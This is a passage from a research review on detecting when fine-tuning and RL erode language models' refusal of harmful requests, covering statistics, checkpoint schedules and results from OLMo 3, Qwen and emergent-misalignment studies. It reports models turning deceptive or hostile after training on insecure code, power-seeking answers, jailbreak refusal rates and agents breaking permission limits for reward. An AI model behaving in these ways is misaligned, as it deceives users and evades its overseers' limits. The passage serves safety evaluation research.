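When a model reasons before it answers, the first token is part of the reasoning, so its probability may be a poor indicator of whether the model will refuse. Testers can skip the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, but this tests a different mode of the model, and the two modes can give different curves. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, each with a different share of harmful answers, and measured how often each copy turned down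 offers of extra resources or power. With reasoning on, this rate barely changed in copies trained on up to 75% harmful answers and was about 9 points lower at 90%. With reasoning off, the same copies showed drops of 5 points at 25% harmful answers, 15 points at 50% and 30 points at 75%.

Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because the reference copy, trained only on correct advice, turned down almost 97% of the offers with reasoning on. But a ceiling cannot explain all of it, since the loss in log-odds at the 75% share was still about 1.7 with reasoning off and only 0.3 with it on. Kaplan varied the training data rather than the length of training, and the result concerns self-interest rather than refusal. Still, RL checkpoints could show the same conflict, with a sudden late drop in one mode and a steady decline in the other.

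Repeated sampling gives a margin for the mode that people actually use. If a model refuses a prompt in k of n responses, a common estimate of the margin is ln((k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5)). With eight responses, this gives 2.8 for eight refusals, 1.6 for seven and 0 for four. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the estimate finite when the model refuses every time, but eight responses are too few to distinguish a 95% refusal rate from 99.9%. A prompt with a true rate of 95% produces eight refusals out of eight about two-thirds of the time. Using 32 responses raises the highest possible estimate to 4.2. Another option, which takes less compute, is to sample several pieces of reasoning, measure the probability after each one that the final answer opens with a refusal token, and average those probabilities before taking the log-odds.

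Responses that run out of tokens need their own category. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded them and asked again, and a later experiment suggested that this had hidden some of the drift.

### How large a change the test can detect

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. With 300 prompts and one response to each, the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about ±3.4 points. With 40 prompts, it is about ±9 points. This formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. Latif and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval for single rates, which runs from 77% to 96% for 36 refusals out of 40.

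The measured difference between two checkpoints includes the sampling error of both. If refusal falls from 90% to 85% on 300 prompts, and the analysis treats the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The 95% interval then runs from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 0.3. A true fall of this size would reach statistical significance slightly less than half the time. The fall would need to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.5 points, to have an 80% chance of detection. Kaplan's test of refusal had 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

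Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt makes a fall in refusals easier to detect without extra testing. Suppose the 5-point fall consists of 25 prompts that switch from refusal to compliance and 10 that switch the other way. An exact McNemar test, which computes the probability that 35 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.017. If 40 prompts switch to compliance and 25 switch to refusal, the net fall is the same but p rises to about 0.08. Comparing prompt by prompt therefore helps most when the model's responses are stable.

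Sampling several responses per prompt makes the estimates more stable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. However, eight responses to each of 300 prompts are not 2,400 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites evidence that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

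Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging helps show that two runs differ, but it makes it harder to tell when a loss began, because a sudden drop looks like a gradual decline over about five checkpoints.

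Safety scores remain noisy even with greedy decoding. Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice on 200 harmful prompts, using greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. One model, which they had trained for safety, scored 3.0 points less safe than its starting model in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other. Their comparison of the outputs suggests that tiny rounding differences changed a token partway through many responses, and the text after that token then differed.

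Judge error is usually a smaller source of random noise. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge model accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability. But judges can differ greatly in strictness. On one shared set of responses, three judge models used by Latif and colleagues labelled about 11%, 16% and 23% unsafe, although they ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order. Changing the judge halfway through a series could therefore create a 12-point step. A constant error rate only makes a real change look smaller. If a judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of other responses, a 10-point fall appears as 9 points. Errors that depend on writing style are harder to correct for, because RL can change how the model writes. Human labels on samples from an early and a late checkpoint would help reveal such errors.

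Testing many checkpoints also makes false onsets more likely. If researchers compare 40 checkpoints with the starting model at the 5% level, about two will differ significantly on average even if nothing has changed. Kaplan checked for this by testing each model twice, and the 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. A sensible rule is to test the starting model several times, since error in its measurement affects every comparison, and to accept an onset only when two or three checkpoints in a row fall outside the range expected from noise.

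Even a very precise test describes only one training run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that results from different random seeds can form two clusters, with an ability present in some runs and absent in others. Averaging over seeds can make a sudden loss look gradual. Suppose each of five runs loses 35 points in a single step, but at step 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 depending on the seed. The average then falls by 7 points every 100 steps, although no single run declined steadily. Researchers should plot the runs individually before averaging them.

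A validation curve from Latif and colleagues shows how little we can conclude from a small test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO to make it safer, and scored it on 40 prompts every 50 steps. The score was the mean of a reward for safe answers, not a refusal rate.

| Step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean validation reward | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.817 |

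Latif and colleagues rightly call the order of the checkpoints uncertain, even though the curve seems to show safety improving until step 150 and then declining. The training rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the validation rewards varied as much, the 95% interval around each score would be about ±0.10, which is wider than the whole gap between the best and worst checkpoints. Two other runs, which used a different training method, also peaked at step 150, so the peak may not be pure chance, but it is not enough to date a change in safety. The reward in all these runs included safety, so even a precise curve would not be evidence about outcome-only rewards.

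### Where to place the checkpoints

No number of prompts can date a loss more finely than the gap between two checkpoints. Closely spaced early checkpoints are particularly valuable because an early, sudden loss could be over before the first routine save. For a run of 1,000 steps, one reasonable schedule is:

- every 5 steps up to step 50
- every 10 steps up to step 100
- every 25 steps up to step 300
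- every 50 steps after that.

This gives 38 checkpoints including the starting model.

The schedule could still miss the shape of a late change, such as one caused by a burst of reward exploitation. Testing a checkpoint often costs more than storing it, so researchers can save more checkpoints than they plan to test. They might save every 10 steps and test every 100, then test more of the saved checkpoints in any interval where refusal changed. If the loss lies between steps 400 and 500, testing step 450 halves the interval, and three or four tests in total locate the loss to within 10 steps. This search assumes that refusal falls once and stays down, so it can miss a brief dip followed by a recovery. Software could also save an extra checkpoint whenever reward, entropy, KL divergence or reasoning length changes unusually fast.

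### Fitting a step and a smooth curve

A statistical fit is a better guide than the eye to how quickly the margin changed. One flexible curve for the margin m at step t is

m(t) = a − d / (1 + exp(−(t − c) / w)),

where a is the starting margin, d is the total loss, c is the midpoint of the change and w is its width. With w close to zero, the curve is a step at c. A large w gives a long slope. The middle 80% of the loss takes about 4.4w steps, so if the 95% interval for w runs from 0 to 20 steps, that part of the loss took no more than about 90 steps. An interval for the width is more useful than a verdict of "sudden" or "gradual", because it also shows how much the data leave open.

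With fewer prompts, such a fit is less able to rule out a sudden loss. For the model that starts at 90% in the first table, the first five refusal rates are 90%, 77%, 55%, 31% and 14%, and a straight line in the margin fits them exactly. With 300 prompts, a single step between two constant rates misses at least one of the five by more than seven standard errors, wherever the step is. With 40 prompts, the best-placed step misses each rate by less than three standard errors, so the data rule it out far less clearly.

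Ordinary significance tests favour a step too readily, because the analyst has searched for the position where it fits best. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate many runs from the fitted smooth curve, with the same number of prompts and the same checkpoints, and count how often a step fits the simulated data as well as it fits the real data. The errors at different checkpoints are also correlated, because each checkpoint is tested on the same prompts. Resampling whole prompts, with all their responses from every checkpoint, preserves this correlation.

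### Choosing the horizontal axis

Training steps show when a change happened, but they are a poor measure of how much the model has changed. A step early in a run, while the learning rate is still rising, may alter the model much less than a later one. Suppose refusal falls from 94% to 62% between steps 500 and 550, while KL divergence from the starting model rises from 0.02 to 0.42. The loss is sudden when plotted against steps, but it could be a steady decline of 8 points for every 0.1 of KL divergence. Both descriptions are correct, so the question to investigate is why the model changed so much in 50 steps, rather than why refusal collapsed.

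Plotting refusal against reward makes it easy to see whether refusal keeps falling while reward is flat, because the points then line up vertically. The reward should be measured on a fixed set of problems, because the average reward on training problems also changes when the problems get harder or easier. KL divergence and reward can both fall during training, so the points may double back, and labelling them with step numbers shows their order.

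### What densely saved supervised runs show

The closest examples of dense checkpointing come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds for most of them. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Seven of these runs showed significant misalignment by the end. For each of the seven, they found the last checkpoint at which the difference was not significant and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

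| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Coding skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

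On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill by that point. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment appears late, but this depends on whether progress is measured by skill learned or by training steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the task at step 8, only a fifth of the way through the run, so its misalignment began fairly early when measured in steps. The average for the seven runs is step 21, about halfway through. The timing also varied with the seed. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

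The checkpoint spacing is unclear. The paper describes saving a checkpoint every 5 steps, but every step number in the table is a multiple of 4 and none is a multiple of 5. Other results in the paper include steps 1, 2, 3 and 31. If the usual gap was 4 or 5 steps, each onset is uncertain by at least a tenth of the run.

The dating rule tends to place onsets late, because a small real difference may not reach significance and a single noisy checkpoint near the end can move the date many steps later. With a larger test, the same rule would probably have dated some onsets earlier. Three of the seven runs became significantly misaligned only after step 28, which could reflect either a sudden late change or a slow rise that crossed the significance threshold near the end. The evidence for a rapid change is better for DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, because the full curve stays near zero until step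 8 and then worsens sharply.

When misalignment appeared depended heavily on the training material. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, it appeared after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss on average, and the last safe checkpoints were between steps 1 and 4. The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93%, which measures skill instead of loss, but the steps also point to a much earlier onset. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to bad medical advice being closer in meaning to the test questions about harm and safety.

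A sudden change in behaviour might show up as a sharp turn in the path the weights take during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such a turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while they trained it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saved the small set of added weights they were training every 5 steps and measured how sharply its path turned. In the first phase of risky training, the sharpness spiked near step 200, as earlier work by another group had suggested it might. The spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not return in later phases. They found no internal transition that reliably predicted the onset of misalignment.

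This is only weak evidence that no such transition exists. Rao and colleagues tested behaviour at every 25th checkpoint, so they tracked it far less finely than the weights. Each test used 50 responses to each of eight questions, so the 400 responses were not all independent. Another of their results is more relevant to interpreting sudden changes. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the lengths.

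Both studies used supervised fine-tuning on data that included examples of bad behaviour from the first step, so their onset dates may not apply to outcome-rewarded RL. They also didn't find much change in refusal. After Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 99.0% for a copy trained on secure code. Its accuracy on a deception test, however, was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% for the secure-code copy. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT. A model can therefore become misaligned on harmless questions while its refusal of harmful ones hardly changes, so the onset of misalignment cannot be used to date the onset of lost refusal.

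## Evidence from publicly released models and checkpoints

Developers of open models often publish a model both before and after reinforcement learning, and a few also publish intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can test these models for refusal without paying for the training. However, the developers chose the data, the reward and the length of training for their own purposes, so comparisons between released models seldom isolate a single cause.

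### Pairs of models before and after RL

Cho and colleagues compared six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models, three of their own and three from other developers, with their starting models. They also tested two models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on worked reasoning. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, including 1,000 from BeaverTails, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The resulting measure is an attack success rate, not a refusal rate. The attack success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RL (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by an average of 24.8 points after SFT.

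The RL average combines increases and decreases. The table below weights the published rate for each prompt set by the number of prompts in that set. Averaging the last column gives a fall of 3.3 points, almost the same as the published figure.

| Starting model | RL training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
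| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |

The overall fall in harmful responses comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised base model that gave harmful responses to most harmful prompts even before this training. The rate of harmful responses rose in the other four runs. The three runs that started from Instruct models matter most here, because only those models had been through refusal training. Their average rise was 2.3 points, with a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.0 if all the responses are independent. Cho and colleagues tested for a rise only in the pooled data, where the large falls in the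 two maths-model runs outweighed it.

The clearest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model. Its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a rise of 5.8 points (interval about 2.9 to 8.7). The average score from a second scoring model, which rates harm from 0 to 4, also rose on that set, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four sets combined, the number of harmful answers hardly changed, from about 40 to 39 out of 418. BeaverTails may contain more requests that the model was only just refusing, or the other sets may be too small to show a change of this size.

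It is also doubtful that the maths models learned to refuse. In the REINFORCE++ run (a different RL algorithm), the harmful rate fell by 20 points, but the average score from the second scoring model fell by only about 0.09 on its four-point scale. The classifier counts only clear and substantial harmful content, so vaguer or less complete answers could have lowered the rate without more refusals.

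The contrast between RL and SFT is less informative than it looks, because the SFT models had learned much more. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%. The RL version scored 16.7%, which is one more problem, while the two SFT versions scored 53.3% and 60.0%. On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the RL version gained only 0.6 points. If refusal weakens in proportion to what a model learns, as the task-pressure explanation predicts, this RL run should have weakened it only slightly. This is a particular concern because Cho and colleagues' training recipe used early stopping. A fair comparison would use RL and SFT models with similar gains in accuracy.

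All the tests used a bare prompt format that ended with "Let's think step by step", instead of the format in which the Instruct models had learned to refuse. Cho and colleagues found that changing the format altered the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter model, so the changes in the table might differ in ordinary chat use. Their results also cannot show when that model became less safe, because they report no intermediate checkpoints.

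Latif and colleagues tested another pair, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that other developers built from it with a mixture of techniques. They used AILuminate, a set of 1,200 hazardous prompts. The unsafe rate was 15.5% for the Instruct model and 18.3% for VibeThinker, but VibeThinker's rate covers only the 765 prompts on which it reached a final answer. Its 140 unsafe answers are 11.7% of all 1,200 prompts, so whether the unsafe rate rose or fell depends on how testers treat unfinished responses.

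### Safety by stage in the OLMo 3 family

The Allen Institute for AI's stage-by-stage releases of OLMo 3 allow a finer comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the 7-billion-parameter versions are related. The Think branch, which reasons at length before answering, goes from the base model through SFT, DPO and RL. The Instruct branch, which answers directly, starts from the Think model after SFT and then goes through its own SFT, DPO and RL. A third group, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL.

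Latif and colleagues tested twelve of these models on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and the 1,200 from AILuminate, with one response per prompt. Both main branches gave far fewer unsafe final answers than the base model at every stage:

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
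| RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The unsafe rate rose during DPO in both branches. On AILuminate, which has more prompts and so gives more precise estimates, it rose by 4.1 points for Instruct and 4.4 for Think, well beyond sampling noise. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that refusal weakened across DPO checkpoints, in a small model based on OLMo 2. In both cases, this happened before any RL.

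RL had a less consistent effect. The Think model became safer on both sets, with its rates falling by 4.6 and 2.9 points (about 2.3 and 1.9 standard errors). On SORRY-Bench it ended slightly safer than it had been after SFT. The Instruct model's rate fell by 1.4 points on one set and rose by 0.9 on the other, both within noise. When Latif and colleagues retested the Instruct SFT model with the same settings, its SORRY-Bench rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%, the same rate they found after RL.

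After SFT, Think's unsafe rate was already 5.9 points higher than Instruct's on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 points higher on AILuminate. These gaps narrowed over the later stages, to 3.7 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points (3.7 to 7.5) in the final models. Comparing only the final models would miss the earlier gaps and could suggest that RL on long reasoning is what makes Think less safe.

The institute's own tests measure refusal more directly. For three sets of jailbreak prompts, *Olmo 3* reports the share of responses that a classifier labelled as refusals, averaged over three runs. The sets are DoAnythingNow (300 prompts), JailbreakTrigger (400) and the harmful part of WildJailbreak (2,000).

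| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | DoAnythingNow | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| 7B Instruct | JailbreakTrigger | 84.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| 7B Instruct | WildJailbreak | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| 32B Instruct | DoAnythingNow | 93.6% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| 32B Instruct | JailbreakTrigger | 91.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| 32B Instruct | WildJailbreak | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% |
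| 7B Think | DoAnythingNow | 19.3% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| 7B Think | JailbreakTrigger | 64.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| 7B Think | WildJailbreak | 23.4% | 27.5% | 39.0% |

In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, refusal fell on all three sets during RL, by 7.7, 6.0 and 3.4 points. Each drop is more than two standard errors, even if we count only one of the three runs. This is the clearest loss of refusal during RL in the OLMo 3 results, but it did not recur in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, where refusal of WildJailbreak prompts rose by 9 points.

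Tests with more openly harmful requests would not have shown the loss. On HarmBench, a set of 320 mostly undisguised harmful requests, the smaller Instruct model's share of safe responses was 94.3% before RL and 94.9% after. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) used an even easier test, 60 prompts from AdvBench, and found that every released OLMo checkpoint after the base model refused nearly all of them. When a model refuses nearly every prompt, its refusal rate is a poor guide to its refusal margin.

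Some of the lost refusal may be a side effect of a change the developers wanted. WildJailbreak also contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The smaller Instruct model answered 88.1% of them after SFT, 96.4% after DPO and 98.0% after RL. Over the same stages it refused fewer of the harmful prompts, which may reflect a general shift toward answering disguised requests, whether harmful or not.

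The large losses during DPO may come from the training data. The institute built many of its preference pairs with an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred response and an answer from a much smaller Qwen model as the rejected one. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B refuses only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, so its answers may have taught the OLMo models to comply more often. The institute did not test this explanation, and the 7-billion-parameter Think model became slightly better at refusing on these same tests during DPO.

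### What the RL stage rewarded

The OLMo 3 results are weaker evidence about outcome-rewarded RL because the reward covered more than maths and code. About a fifth of the Think branch's 104,869 RL prompts and 29% of the Instruct branch's 171,950 were general chat. Another language model scored the quality of each answer to these prompts, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

Some of the chat prompts may have been harmful requests. The institute took part of its chat data from the SFT set of an earlier project, Tülu 3, and reused that project's safety prompts in the SFT stage of OLMo 3. If some of those safety prompts were in the RL data with refusals as their reference answers, RL would have rewarded refusal directly. *Olmo 3* lists no separate safety set among the RL data and gives no count of harmful chat prompts.

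The RL-Zero models show how much the choice of reward can matter. Five models started from the same base model, and each had a different RL task. Latif and colleagues found these unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate:

- following precise instructions: 10.3% and 13.9%
- a mixture of tasks: 20.2% and 25.8%
- code: 25.7% and 32.8%
- maths: 35.1% and 39.2%
- general chat: 55.7% and 59.3%.

Rewarding the quality of chat answers produced the highest unsafe rate, 45 points above the rate for instruction following on both sets. Training on maths left the unsafe rates close to the base model's 39.0% and 35.4%. These runs do not measure a loss of refusal, because the base model did not consistently refuse before training. A low unsafe rate also does not show that a model refused, since one trained to satisfy formatting rules might respond to a harmful request with harmless text. Comparisons with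 the base model are less reliable than comparisons among the five trained models, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and used a chat format for the trained models.

### One long run at two points

The institute released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1. The DPO model serves as step 0.

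| Measure | Step 0 | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, DoAnythingNow | 15.6% | 20.2% | 54.7% |
| Refusal, JailbreakTrigger | 69.6% | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Refusal, WildJailbreak (harmful) | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 69.7% | 73.5% | 89.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

The model became much better at refusing harmful requests, especially after step 750. On all four measures of safety, the log-odds of the average rate rose two to three times as fast per step after step 750 as before it, so the steeper rise is not just a result of converting log-odds into rates. The model also began to refuse more harmless requests, but by only 7 points, compared with 46 points on the harmful prompts in the same set.

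Refusal rose even though the run had no KL penalty and lasted thousands of steps, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of prior drift. The result might still be compatible with drift if the model had little refusal of jailbreaks left to lose, or if the chat rewards favoured refusal strongly enough to outweigh the drift.

Loss of diversity cannot by itself explain the rise in refusals. If RL had only made each prompt's more likely response even more likely, refusals could have increased only on prompts where the model already refused at least half the time. The average refusal rate was 17.5% at the start, so at most 35% of the prompts could have met that condition (35% × 0.5 = 17.5%). The average could therefore have risen to 35% at most, about half of the 71.7% the institute measured.

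The last two points are 1,550 steps apart, too far to tell whether the later rise was sudden. Over the same period, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4% at step 0 to 47.6% and then 68.1%. Reasoning about safety rules and following detailed instructions might draw on similar skills, but the two increases could also be separate effects of longer training.

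### Power-seeking text at sixteen checkpoints

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured a different behaviour, power-seeking, at more closely spaced checkpoints. It tested the 7-billion-parameter Think model after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RL and at the end. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The test's 76 scenarios might draw out this kind of reasoning, as well as deception and hidden misbehaviour. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as power-seeking.

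| Checkpoint | SFT | DPO | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 450 | Step 800 | Step 1,375 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking responses | 25.0% | 38.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 46.1% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Mean score | 0.303 | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.366 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.287 | 0.255 | 0.224 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise in power-seeking during RL, a peak at step 200 and a later decline. The decline is well supported. Power-seeking responses fell from 29 out of 76 in the DPO model to 9 out of 76 in the final model. Between the SFT model and the final model, 13 scenarios switched away from power-seeking and 3 switched towards it (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.02).

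The evidence for a rise during RL is much weaker. Most of the increase from the SFT level came during DPO. The five checkpoints from step 50 to step 175 averaged 37.1%, slightly below the DPO model's rate. The rate was higher at step 200, but its 95% interval runs from 34.2% to 57.9%, and the difference from the DPO model is only six scenarios. By the next checkpoint, step 275, the rate was back to 38.2%. The mean score, which does not depend on the 0.5 threshold, has a smaller peak. A rate that stayed roughly level for several hundred steps and then fell would fit the results about as well.

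Disagreement between judges adds to the doubt. A second judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55.3% of the responses at step 200, the lowest agreement for any checkpoint. Two judges that each labelled 46% of responses as power-seeking at random would agree on about 50%. Agreement was 88.2% for the final model, where most responses gave the judges little to disagree about.

The response limit may matter even more. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, but the OLMo reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during RL, so many of the responses were probably unfinished reasoning. If later checkpoints spent more of their first 1,024 tokens restating the scenario, the measured rate would fall even if their eventual plans were just as power-seeking. Repeating the test on a few checkpoints with a higher limit would show whether this happened.

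Alparslan and colleagues controlled for the wording of the scenarios. Their labels for wording, such as whether a scenario used openly harmful language, explained about 15% of the variation in scores. When they removed a pattern associated with harmful wording, the fall from SFT to the final model did not change. The result is therefore less likely to reflect the tone of the prompts, but these checks do not address the length limit.

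Two of their suggested explanations for the decline also have problems. One is that a constraint kept the model close to a reference model, but OLMo 3's RL stage had no KL penalty. The other is that RL concentrated probability on responses that were already likely, so rarer power-seeking responses disappeared. However, the test used greedy decoding, and this sharpening alone does not change greedy answers.

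For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Alparslan and colleagues tested only the SFT and final versions. The power-seeking rate fell from 35.5% (95% interval 25.0% to 46.1%) to 22.4% (13.2% to 32.9%). Their tests on the continuous scores gave p-values of about 0.03. On the yes-or-no labels, 17 scenarios switched away from power-seeking and 7 switched towards it, and a two-sided exact test gives p ≈ 0.06. Because they tested no intermediate checkpoints, these results do not show whether the larger model followed the same path as the smaller one.

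The rate of power-seeking text does not measure refusal in either model. During DPO, the smaller Think model's power-seeking rate rose by 13 points, but its share of safe responses on HarmBench also rose, from 67.8% to 72.7%. The power-seeking scenarios mostly ask the model to manage a project or carry out a task, so a model can avoid power-seeking in all of them and still comply with a harmful request.

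Researchers could still use the same checkpoints to find when refusal changed. This model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak rose from 27.5% to 39.0% during RL, and with 2,000 prompts the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is only about 1.5 points. Testing the 13 intermediate checkpoints on WildJailbreak would show whether refusal rose steadily or mostly after step 450, when power-seeking text declined. To find when refusal is lost, researchers would need a similar series of checkpoints from the RL stage of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model.

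## Evidence from training runs with safety measured along the way

Researchers who run the training themselves can choose the reward, compare training recipes and test safety during the run. Three recent studies took this approach. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering models to use a search tool and tested how the models handled harmful requests. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared RL with and without safety prompts. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested whether an agent kept to stated limits on its permissions.

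| Experiment | Models followed during training | Reward | Safety measure followed | Checkpoints and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agents | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B | Exact match, with credit for format and retrieval | Harmlessness of search queries | Four checkpoints over 200 steps, one seed |
| With and without safety prompts | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Score from a judge model | Share of harmful requests without a harmful answer | Numbers not stated |
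| Permission limits | Qwen3.5-4B | Task score | Rule-breaking that raises the score | "Selected checkpoints", number not stated; one model per condition |

None of the three studies provides a refusal curve with closely spaced checkpoints and several seeds. The search-agent study comes closest, because it measured refusal before and after training, but the curve it reports is for search queries.

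### Search agents that still refuse

Yang and colleagues trained four models that already refused harmful requests: Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. The training used factual questions from two public datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the model reasons, writes a search query, reads the results and either searches again or answers. Runs searched either a copy of Wikipedia or the web, and used either GRPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. They ran every combination of model, algorithm and search tool, for a total of 16 configurations with one seed each.

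The reward depended mainly on the final answer, but not only on it:

- A correct answer earned 1.0 in the required format and 0.8 otherwise.
- A wrong answer in the required format earned 0.3 if the search results contained the correct answer, and 0.2 if they did not.
- A wrong answer in the wrong format earned 0.1.
- A response in the wrong format with no answer earned nothing.

The required format includes a search, so a model that answered correctly from memory would lose 0.2. This reward therefore directly encourages searching, and a plain refusal would earn nothing. A maths run also gives nothing for a refusal but doesn't reward searching, which limits how far these results apply to other kinds of outcome-rewarded RL.

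Yang and colleagues tested safety with one-sentence harmful requests from four benchmarks, with 871 in the main set. A judge model rated the strength of each refusal and the harmlessness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The results are averages, so a refusal score of 92.5 means an average rating of 4.7 out of 5, not that the model refused 92.5% of requests.

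On ordinary harmful requests, refusal hardly changed:

| Model and search tool | Refusal before RL | Refusal after RL | Answer safety before RL | Answer safety after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 7B, web | 95.8 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3B, web | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

Refusal changed most in Qwen with web search, where it fell by 4.7 points. But the starting Qwen model's score differed by 4.0 points between the two search set-ups, so this drop is weak evidence of lost refusal. Answer safety fell in all four comparisons, though by a point or less in Llama.

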